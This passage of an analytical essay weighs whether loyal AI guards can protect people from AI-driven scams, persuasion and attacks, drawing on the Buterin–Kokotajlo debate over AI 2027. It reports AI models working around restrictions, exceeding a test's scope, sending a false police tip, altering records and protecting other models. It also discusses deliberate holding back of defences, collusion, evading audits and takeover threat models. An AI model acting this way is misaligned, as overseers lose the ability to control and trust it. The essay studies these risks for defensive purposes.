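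He is probably right about that narrow question, but protecting life-critical systems also raises harder ones that can't be settled by searching for coding mistakes. For example, a hospital must decide who may change a patient's dose when the usual doctor is unreachable. Patients may suffer in an emergency if the rule is too strict, but an attacker can exploit a rule that is too loose simply by following it.

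Buterin's argument also requires defenders to have good tools. Anthropic now lets Claude Security customers scan their code with a later model, Mythos 5, but gives them only the results. This helps developers without giving attackers the model, though it leaves one company to decide whom to help. Buterin would rather capable AI spread widely, and worries more about one actor getting far ahead. The British warning partly supports him, since attackers already use cheap open models, but those models are weaker than the ones Anthropic is withholding.

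Old systems are the biggest obstacle. Developers can fix new code before release, but PHP was already running most of the world's websites when its flaws came to light, and years of other people's work depended on its existing behaviour. Industrial equipment can be even harder to fix, because it may outlast the company that made it. If owners of pump controllers replace 5% of the original machines each year, half will still be in use ten years after a perfectly secure model goes on sale. AI could help rewrite the old controllers' software, but someone would still have to test the new version on pumps that supply a town.

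Buterin argued in response to *AI 2027* that if 100 million superintelligent AIs can't write secure code, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a strong argument that such AIs could write secure code, but weaker evidence of how soon old machines would be replaced.

Buterin acknowledges that hardware needs similar improvement. Secure software offers little protection on a chip with a hidden back door, and a chip can't be replaced by a download as software can. He points to IRIS, a project to make chips easier to verify, and suggests building checks into the manufacturing of critical components. These measures would protect future chips, including those in the teacher's next phone, but would not show whether the chips in her current phone are sound.

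Human error would remain even if both software and hardware were perfect. A bank's payment system can work as intended and still send money to a thief if the request looks genuine. At one of the banks in Project Glasswing, an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank notice the fraud and stop the payment, a task much closer to that of the teacher's guard than to finding a flaw in code.

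## Whether the guard itself can be trusted

Every defence described so far assumes that the guard is loyal to its principal. If it isn't, the retired teacher may be worse off than with no guard, because the guard has read all her mail and she is used to believing what it tells her.

### Four ways a guard can fail

A guard may never have been loyal. Its developers may try to train an AI that cares about the people it serves, but end up with one that has other goals and has learned that people keep using an AI that seems helpful. It might screen the teacher's messages faithfully for years and then let one through because it serves those goals. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that altered records or hid a code change. In some cases the model pursued its own aim against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model. Protecting other AIs would be a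 serious defect in a guard that has to report on them. The case studies show that such behavior is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

Another guard might serve its maker's interests over the user's. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who found that most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the operator gently nudged them to. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a bias that is much harder to see, in which a shopping assistant favours a sponsor through the questions it asks. It might ask the teacher about cameras, because the sponsor's phone has a good one, and never about battery life, which matters more to her. She answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from her answers, but she still gets the wrong phone. The test used simulated shoppers,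 so it shows that such a bias is possible but not how much it harms real people.

Hostile content can corrupt even a loyal guard. The guard has to read suspicious material to judge it, and language models don't always separate the text they are examining from the instructions they should follow. The trading site might contain text that gets the guard to tell the teacher the site is genuine. The damage may end with that one answer, but it lasts longer if the attacker also changes what the guard has stored about her, which is the write attack that Schneier warned about.

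Finally, the guard may share blind spots with the attacker because developers trained both in much the same way. If neither model can detect the philosophical error in a conversation like the one Dai described, even an honest guard won't flag it. The attacker can still persuade people with an argument whose error it can't detect.

### The argument about loyalty in *AI 2027*

Buterin proposed protecting people from superhuman persuasion by giving each person a loyal AI analyser, which could be slightly weaker than the AI trying to persuade them. Kokotajlo objected in July 2025 that in the scenario's catastrophic ending, nobody ever learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. OpenBrain, the fictional American company in the lead, wrongly believes it has solved the problem. Outside researchers might discover how to align a human-level AI in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AIs might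 have obstructed them. The main Chinese company has raced just as hard, so its AIs are misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese guard anyway.

The objection is strong if every leading developer fails to align its AI, as the scenario assumes, but much weaker if even one succeeds. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, thought it mattered more whether people could learn to evaluate alignment by 2028 than whether they could build an aligned human-level AI. With a reliable test, people could at least find out that the AIs guarding them were misaligned before depending on them.

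Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related problem in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. In the scenario, AI would have to design all the new defensive technology, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. If a defence stood in the way of a takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski doubted that even hundreds of AI companies would solve this, since they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

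This is sabotage by omission, which requires no openly hostile act. Tom Davidson asked whether an AI could hold back without being noticed. If people caught it missing an insight it should have had, they could train it not to do so again, which might even remove the misalignment. Kokotajlo thought holding back would be fairly easy. The AIs could make a show of funding many defensive projects, except the ones that would stop them, and people would never agree that the gaps were evidence of bad intent. He compared this to OpenAI. He thought the company would be investing in better corporate governance if its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power. He said it wasn't doing so, and that this didn't look suspicious because there was no consensus that it obviously should.

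Davidson then proposed that OpenBrain's employees could test their AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and separately asking human experts for 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train against it. He admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make this much effort and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

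Comparing an AI's ideas with the experts' list is difficult because honest AIs miss ideas too. Suppose an honest AI has a 60% chance of thinking of each of the 50 ideas on the list. It will match about 30, give or take three or four. An AI that deliberately leaves out the two ideas most dangerous to it will match about 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts would have to recognize that the missing ideas were the important ones. They might also ask a weaker AI that they have more reason to trust, since weaker wardens still helped people against stronger advisers. But comparing lists would not catch an AI that proposes every good idea and then builds one of them badly.

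Kokotajlo answered with the same comparison. He said outside experts could list the ten best things OpenAI might do about concentrated power, and OpenAI might well be doing none of them, yet there was no outcry. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, replied that a few nonprofits would have little influence on OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a lot. He thought a company's influence over its own AIs was more like the latter. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and distrusted the AI. He had been imagining that the leaders trusted it and perhaps a few lower-ranking employees were worried.

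Much of the disagreement is therefore about the people running the company. Davidson's test takes little effort if they already suspect the AI, but leaders who trust it are unlikely to run the test or act on a bad result.

### Working around restrictions

Current models are a long way from those in the scenario, but they don't always stay within the limits people set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude models working on real websites and servers got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to avoid limits on their web-reading tool, and a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved US government websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku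 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched the description.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), the company describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around obstacles instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but noted that people give AI ambiguous tasks every day.

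The model was trying to do its job, so its persistence wasn't treachery, but it would still be a bad trait in a guard. Suppose the teacher allows her guard only to advise her, and she is about to ignore its advice and send the money. The guard is failing by its own measure, and a persistent one might find a way to block the payment, acting in her place without her consent.

A more severe case occurred in a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. Few guards would work under such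 conditions, so this rate does not estimate how often a guard would misbehave. The result is still a reason to enforce a guard's limits with technical barriers as well as instructions.

### Loyal guards that get in each other's way

Even a loyal guard has to deal with other people's guards. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that served a whole group with a team of personal agents, one for each person. In 77 scenarios, the group shared something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. The teams of personal agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings, even when the agents could message each other.

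The clinic test is the closest to a guard's work. Urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, and the agents succeeded if they got the urgent patient seen in time and found a new slot for whoever lost their appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, a shared agent running Claude Opus 5 succeeded 84.6% of the time, and personal agents running the same model succeeded 70.2% of the time. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 92.6% and 56.9%. Missing information often wasn't the cause of failure, since in 80% of the cases that the personal Opus 5 agents missed, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end.

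In the food orders and travel bookings, one person made a request, such as to eat early because of a medicine. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the personal agents did. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent a message about the request, but in a third to a half of cases it acted before the message was in view. In most runs, at least one agent also made a change that went against the request. Another Claude model judged that more than half of the runs with Claude agents contained an unsupported claim about somebody, but the researchers had not compared its judgments with those of humans.

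Buterin's proposal gives each person their own guard, so these results count somewhat against it. During an epidemic, for example, a thousand loyal guards might all try to get the people they protect into the same few hospital beds. But none of the scenarios tested protection against an attacker, and anyone who corrupted a shared guard would reach everyone it protects at once.

Better rules may let people keep personal guards. With stricter booking instructions, personal Opus 5 agents succeeded in 95.3% of all the clinic cases, compared with 84.3% for the shared agent without those instructions. For the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures after adding a check that made an agent read its waiting messages before it committed. The Opus 5 agents then honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the check. Putting one agent in charge of checkout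 made almost no difference to the group orders, although a lead agent helped a great deal with the computing budget. Designers would probably have to find the right rules separately for each shared resource.

One person's guard may consist of several agents. One could read the teacher's mail while others check websites and watch her bank account. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams can be less safe than a single agent, even when all the agents share a goal. In one task, either one agent or a team of nine built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both.

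The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 points with two Opus models. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so teams of stronger models are not always worse. A developer who has tested only a single agent therefore has a poor basis for predicting how a team will behave.

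Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members kept to their own part of the software. They were less likely than an agent working alone to test the whole system, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. Across all the models, a single agent caught 24 points more sepsis than a team, but the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, noticed harm and tried to repair it. The explanation worked less well for the news task, and the study tested only versions of Claude.

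Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and give the team a written safety specification. For the teacher, this would mean making one agent responsible for protecting her savings, with the authority to overrule the agents that read mail or check links.

The sepsis results also support Kokotajlo's side of the argument about omissions. Nothing suggests that these agents wanted patients to die, yet they left behind untested software and known problems that nobody had taken on. A careful saboteur would leave much the same record, so an inspector could not infer much about motive from it.

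### Which remedy addresses which failure

The four main remedies are running the guard locally, using several guards from different makers, having outsiders audit the guard and imposing a legal duty of loyalty. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would affect the four failures.

| Remedy | Never loyal | Serves its maker | Corrupted while reading | Shares blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
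| Local operation | No help | Stops later interference | No help | No help |
| Several makers | Helps unless the guards collude | Helps if the makers' interests differ | Helps if the attack works on only one model | Helps little |
| Outside audits | Helps if the guard can't recognize a test | Helps | Finds weaknesses that auditors test for | Helps if people do some of the checking |
| Legal duty of loyalty | Little help | Helps most | Gives makers a reason to prevent it | No help |

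A guard that runs on the teacher's own computer can keep her data from its maker, and the maker can't change its behaviour unless she installs an update. But the model may already favour the maker when she downloads it, which running it locally won't fix, and hostile messages can still reach it. Buterin opens *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* by warning readers not to copy his methods and assume they are secure. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reports his suggestion that people who can't afford the hardware could buy a computer with a small group and share it, which would require them to trust one another with it.

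Using guards from different makers is a good way to expose commercial bias, since two companies will seldom have the same sponsor. The separate data store that Schneier proposes in IEEE Security & Privacy would make this easier, because it would work with many different models. It would also record who had used the data, which could help trace tampering.

A second maker does much less about blind spots. If two guards each miss 10% of manipulative messages and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, the share that gets past both is

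0.1² + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.082

or 8.2%, so the second guard has added very little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, including forecasters with nothing else in common.

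Studies of AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, provide closer evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies share errors about as much as judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, although disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the correlation. A warning from either of two guards is still useful, but the teacher should not be greatly reassured when both approve a message.

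If many people's guards are built on the same model, they may also all react the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning about other drivers pushed AI agents in the same direction even when their past experience differed. A misleading alert could similarly lead guards to send everyone in a town to the same clinic, whereas people deciding for themselves would have made different choices.

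If the guards were never loyal, the value of having several depends on whether they would cooperate with each other. Finnveden thought several misaligned superintelligences would probably join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them could inform on the rest, and that people could offer it a deal backed by legal institutions. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, and thought that once AIs were capable enough, people could no longer judge which one to believe. The case studies of models protecting other models suggest that developers should test for collusion well before AIs become that capable.

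Outside audits can address all four failures to some degree. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic found a fourth only while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, so the audit was useful even before METR had examined those records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case as serious, but Claude might overlook the same things as the models it was checking.

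Auditors can also examine a developer's reasoning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The company published METR's independent review alongside the report.

Rare betrayals are the hardest to catch. If a guard handles 10,000 messages and is dishonest about one, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of seeing that one. Auditors can do better by sending messages that a disloyal guard would want to let through, but a disloyal guard that recognizes the test will block them. Marchal and colleagues make falsifiability one of their conditions for trusting an AI that handles knowledge, meaning that others must be able to show when it is wrong. Guards could meet part of this condition by keeping the original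 of everything they withhold or rewrite.

A legal duty of loyalty is aimed mainly at the companies that make AI systems. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that AI assistants have no fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in someone else's best interests, as a guardian must for a child. An assistant can therefore favour an advertiser over its user without telling the user. A fiduciary duty would require it to disclose the conflict, and might require it to decline to answer if the conflict was serious enough. The law can do little to deter an AI that was never loyal, because a court can punish only the company, which may have believed its product was safe.

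*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that the first advertisements in AI assistants were disclosed with clear labels. Users can also partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* found that the most effective request a user could add made ten open-source models recommend the sponsored option 47 times less often on average, and stopped two OpenAI models from recommending it at all. But such requests help only people who suspect a bias, and neither a label nor a request for a table would reveal that the teacher's assistant never asked about battery life. A regulator with the records of 10,000 conversations might notice that the assistant stopped asking about it whenever the sponsor's phone had a poor battery.

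## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

Even a perfectly loyal guard will fail if attacks are cheap and stopping them is expensive. The offence-defence balance is the ratio of what defenders must spend to cancel an attack to what the attacker spent on it. If a swindler spends $1,000 on fake trading sites, and banks, phone companies and guards must together spend $10,000 to keep people away from them, the ratio is ten.

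### What a bad ratio does to long-run influence

In Christiano's imagined world, unaligned AI holds 1% of resources and humans hold 99%. When defence takes ten times the resources of attack, the AI can force humans to use 10% of the world's resources on defence by using everything it has on attack. If the defence holds, humans still have 89% of the original resources and the AI has nothing left to invest, so it has no influence over the long-run future.

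Wearing defenders down pays only when the cost ratio exceeds the ratio of the two sides' resources. If the attacker starts with a share *a* of all resources and spends *x*, and each unit of attack costs the defenders *c* units, the attacker's share of what remains is

(*a* − *x*) / (1 − *x* − *cx*)

This grows with *x* only if the ratio *c* is greater than (1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is the attacker's share of resources. An attacker with 1% of resources therefore needs a ratio above 99, one with 10% needs a ratio above 9, and one with 25% needs a ratio above 3.

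Threatening an attack can take fewer resources than carrying one out. If the AI could attack at any time, humans have to keep 10 units in defence while the AI invests its 1 unit peacefully. The AI's share of resources then rises from 1% to only 1.1%, but the defence has to continue for as long as the threat does. If the AI's resources grow by 20% a year and defence holds human growth to 18%, the AI's share reaches 2.3% after 50 years and about 23% after 200.

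Blackmail could work much faster. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes a minority with 1% of the world that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets an even split. The other 99% cannot copy this strategy. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem is. Making defence cheap relative to attack would not solve it, because the majority would need a defence that almost never fails.

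The ratio also leaves out stopping the attacker directly. Christiano noted that a large majority can often stop a minority this way, and arresting one swindler may cost less than shielding every possible victim. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down the wolves, because hunting tends to require a dominant power with universal surveillance, which a hostile AI could take over. Kokotajlo also prefers armour but thinks it isn't always an option. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't feasibly give everyone effective body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy however well everyone else is armoured.

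### Gaps first, then saturation

The amount of attack spending needed to overcome each dollar of defence can change as both sides spend more. A common definition treats this ratio as fixed, so if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, then $6 million should just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled ground invasions and searches for software flaws, and found that in each case growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

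In their software model, a program has a fixed number of flaws. The attacker and the defender each find some of them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, an attacker who finds *A* of them can expect to use *A* × (1 − *D*/100), where *D* is the number the defender finds. The attacker can expect to use 9 flaws if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, 9 again if each finds 90, and none if both find all 100.

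When attackers and defenders each put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so gaps remain in the defence. The number of flaws is limited, so the gaps close as both sides search more. Similarly, a thinly defended border has weak points where an attacker can concentrate, but its length is fixed, so enough troops will eventually cover it. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost was one reason the Maginot Line of fortifications did not cover the Belgian border.

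The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover everything, which isn't always possible. In missile defence, if each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, then on average one of 10 missiles gets past 10 interceptors, and 100 of 1,000 get past 1,000. A ship also can't launch unlimited interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker.

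The software model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find and that nobody adds new ones. By early November 2026, open-source maintainers had released fixes for about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If defenders in the model find all 100 flaws but fix one in eight, an attacker who finds 90 can still use about 79 of them. Better search tools alone won't get defenders to the later stage, in which growth favours them.

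Defenders benefit when both sides use similar tools, because both then tend to find the same flaws, and the defender is more likely to have already fixed the flaws the attacker finds. In persuasion, however, blind spots that the guard shares with the attacker help the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) to future work. Airborne disease seems to fit their pattern quite well if we treat rooms, rather than germs, as the points to defend, because clean air stops the most contagious diseases only when nearly every room has it.

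Persuasion is a harder case, because nobody can list every argument that might work on a person. It may be more like missile defence, in that each message has some chance of getting through. But a person reads only so many messages a day, however many swindlers there are. A protective AI system with more computing power can check each of those messages more thoroughly, while the attackers compete for the same limited attention. This advantage is limited if repeated checks make the same mistakes, as checks by similar models often do.

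History may be a reason for optimism. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that new technologies seldom tilt the balance for long. Part of its evidence is a graph of death rates in conflict, which shows no apparent long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that this stability is interesting but objects that deaths don't measure the balance. For example, a country that is very easy to conquer might surrender with few deaths. A graph covering centuries could also hide a bad decade, and a decade may be all that matters if AI is advancing quickly.

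### A guard that is nearly as capable

Buterin's case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* depends on four conditions: people have AI that is loyal to them, this AI is nearly as capable as the attacker's, it is in place before the attack, and a partly effective defence is enough to deter an attacker. Even if loyal AI exists, which the previous section showed is far from certain, the other three conditions may not hold.

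How far a guard lags in capability depends on how fast AI improves. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task, timed by how long it takes a skilled human, can be before a model succeeds only half the time. This length was doubling about every seven months when Buterin wrote in July 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months for METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, a model that is *t* months behind can handle tasks only 1/2^(*t*/3.6) as long.

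| Guard's lag | Gap if ability doubles every 7 months | Gap if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 100-fold |

An AI guard six months behind the best public models is now at about the same disadvantage as one a year behind was in 2025. The best public models can do tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. By this measure, a guard six months behind could handle tasks that take a person about eight and a half hours, and a guard a year behind could handle tasks that take less than three.

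The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change would put the six-month gap between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The task lengths are much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

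A guard that stays six months behind attackers may also fall further behind in ability every year, because AI progress appears to be accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research.

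Task length is only a rough measure of how strong an attack is. A model that can complete programming tasks ten times as long doesn't necessarily fool ten times as many people. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, a warden no more capable than the victim gave most of the protection that a warden as capable as the attacker did. But in hacking, a small gain in capability could matter a great deal if it let a model complete the last step of a break-in.

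Real work is also messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. If attacks resemble real work, a guard's lag matters less than the table suggests.

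Models have improved less at tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. That result bears directly on the conversation Dai imagined. One reason for the difference is that developers can train a model more easily when a computer can check its answers.

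Attackers may have an advantage in persuasion because they can measure success more easily. A swindler can check whether the money arrived and train a model to make that happen more often. Developers of a protective system would need to know whether the person would have approved of the payment after a week's thought. Fraud is still easier to guard against than moral persuasion, because victims eventually report their losses and developers can learn from those reports. Developers don't get similar reports from people who have adopted the wrong moral theory.

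Whether defence keeps pace also depends on the gap between the attacker's model and the model the defender can actually use. For a small waterworks, this gap matters much more than the one between the world's two best laboratories. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes underfunded organizations with old computer systems that face attackers equipped with AI but can't use AI defences. A whole country can be in the same position if it can't afford the best models, or if the government of the country that makes them cuts off access.

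### A guard that is ready in time

In July 2025 Kokotajlo doubted that a defender could safely be even six months behind. He thought that if progress was fast enough, an AI with a six-month lead would probably find a strategy the defenders had missed or a way to sabotage their preparations. He would have been more hopeful if several companies had been within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would still have needed a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra alignment work to set a company back more than three months.

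Tom Davidson replied that it takes years to build physical infrastructure and to carry out an AI takeover, so six months seemed fine. *My response to AI 2027* similarly argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then.

Suppose a hostile AI needs four years to build the robots and power stations that would let it do without people. A defender starts preparing six months later and takes three years to refit buildings, so the defences are ready with six months to spare. If the refitting takes five years, the defences are eighteen months late, and they would still be a year late if the defender had started on the same day as the AI. In that case, the rollout lag, which is the time between a defence becoming possible and being in place, matters more than the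 AI's six-month lead.

Davidson's reply is convincing when attackers need an industrial base, as in *AI 2027*, where the AI builds factories before it kills anyone. But a terrorist with a pathogen, or an AI that aims only to pose a credible threat, doesn't need to replace human workers first. Persuasion needs hardly any physical preparation, and a persuasive AI could use the years of construction to talk people out of installing defences.

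Buterin's comparison also assumes that the second-strongest AI gets access to the buildings, but many owners would have to agree to the work and pay for it. A hostile AI that already runs a company's factories can use them without getting permission from thousands of owners. Kokotajlo expected the hostile AI to have a further advantage because the leading companies would by then have bought, merged with or crushed most of their rivals.

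Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, has since written that he expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He also thinks it moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence, though a shortage of computing power might still slow it down. Faster AI progress would not speed up factory approvals or the setting of cement, so his earlier reply still has some force. But it would leave people less time to begin slow work, such as refitting buildings, before anyone can mount a serious attack.

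Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, doubted that people would deploy defences in time even if they could. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, he asked where he could find an AI to talk people *out* of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that some people develop in conversations with chatbots) and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest massively in fast defences.

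The obstacles to protecting people from manipulation by chatbots are probably not only technical. Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories suggests that an AI can undo false beliefs that another AI has encouraged. Psychosis is harder to treat than a mistaken opinion, and someone who trusts a chatbot's account of a secret mission is unlikely to ask a second chatbot whether it is true. The company that runs the first chatbot is in the best position to help, but few customers ask for this protection before they need it.

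There is plenty of demand for protection against scams, and companies have built it. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) predicts this pattern. It estimates that outsiders may be able to bring forward an obviously profitable tool by only a few weeks or months, but might bring forward a tool by many months or even years if the profit is less clear or the tool is harder to imagine.

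Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend preparing for a protective tool before the underlying AI is good enough to run it. People could collect training data, build the user interface, earn the public's trust and get institutions ready to adopt the tool. Saving even a little time could let a protective ability arrive before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. At METR's current rate, getting a guard to people 3.6 months sooner halves the gap in ability it faces. This work can also begin without general agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous ability often requires many developers to cooperate.

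Buterin's plan to protect politicians, officials and key programmers first would greatly shorten the rollout lag, because they number in the thousands rather than billions, but it would do nothing for ordinary people such as teachers. The plan makes the most sense if the decisions that matter all fall within one election cycle, as they do in *AI 2027*.

### When a partial defence deters

A defence that often fails can still prevent an attack if the attacker has something to lose. *My response to AI 2027* applies this lower standard to biological defence. An AI that already holds a powerful position may not risk it on an attack that will probably go wrong.

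Suppose an AI expects 30% of the influence over the long-run future if it stays peaceful. If it strikes and wins, it gets all of the influence, and if it fails, people shut it down and it gets none. Striking increases its expected influence only if the chance of success is above 30%. Defences that cut that chance from 90% to 20% would deter it, even though they would still fail against one strike in five.

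The same defences would not deter an AI with only 1% to lose, because a 20% chance of gaining everything is worth far more than a guaranteed 1%. They would be even less effective against one that expects people to retrain or replace it next month. Deterrence therefore works best on AIs that are already powerful and secure. People who catch an AI misbehaving face an awkward choice, because threatening to shut it down may give it a reason to attack.

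Kokotajlo objected that defenders who foil the first strike could still lose the war. In the scenario, the hostile AI commands an enormous force of robots and drones built in both the United States and China. A power grid that no AI could hack would not let France defeat that army. Suppose the AI in the example has a 20% chance of winning with its first strike and a 60% chance of winning the war if that strike fails. Its total chance is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%, which is high enough that it would attack despite the defences.

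Lukas Finnveden suggested that governments could have different companies' AIs run different military units, so that no single AI controls the whole force. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could arm itself in a way that would be safe even if all of the leading company's AIs were hostile. But he didn't expect it to, because doing so would slow the country down in a race with China, its leaders would already believe the AIs were loyal, and the AIs would be very good at politics. The AIs running different units might also collude.

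Deterrence also requires that a failed attack leave the attacker worse off. A failed plague would probably reveal that someone had tried to kill many people, but a failed attempt at persuasion may look like an ordinary message, and the teacher's friend can move on to another retired teacher. Deposits of the kind Christiano proposed would make failure expensive, but only when someone recognizes the message as harmful.

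### Persuasion, biology and software compared

| | Persuasion | Biology | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first? | Usually the attacker, because guards react to messages | Defenders can clean the air early, but the attacker chooses the pathogen | Developers can search new code before release, while old code is open to everyone |
| How fast does a fix spread? | Within hours to existing guards, but nobody can patch a mind | Months for medicines and years for buildings | Hours to download, but often months to install |
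| Can one failure be fatal? | Often costly for the victim, rarely fatal for a society | Yes, because a disease spreads by itself | Usually not, unless lives depend on the system |

Of the three, biology has the worst cost ratio for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. An attacker pays only to release a pathogen once, because infected people then spread it. If engineering a plague cost $1 million and cleaning the air for eight billion people cost $20 per person per year, defenders would spend $160,000 a year for every dollar the attacker spent.

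But $160 billion a year would be less than 0.2% of the world's economic output. The cost wouldn't double if a second group of terrorists released another plague, because the same filters would work against both, and against influenza. A defence that costs far more than an attack can be affordable if it covers every attack of its kind. Time is the greater difficulty in biology, since millions may die before a defence is in place.

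Evidence on software is more evenly divided. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the usual reasons to expect attackers to win. Attackers need only one working method and can keep trying after many failures, while defenders have to keep hospitals and other services running during repairs. But the paper found no significant difference between the two sides' success when it set AI agents against each other in hacking contests, where a defence counted only if the system also stayed available. This result is consistent with near-parity but doesn't prove it, and hacking contests are much simpler than hospital computer systems.

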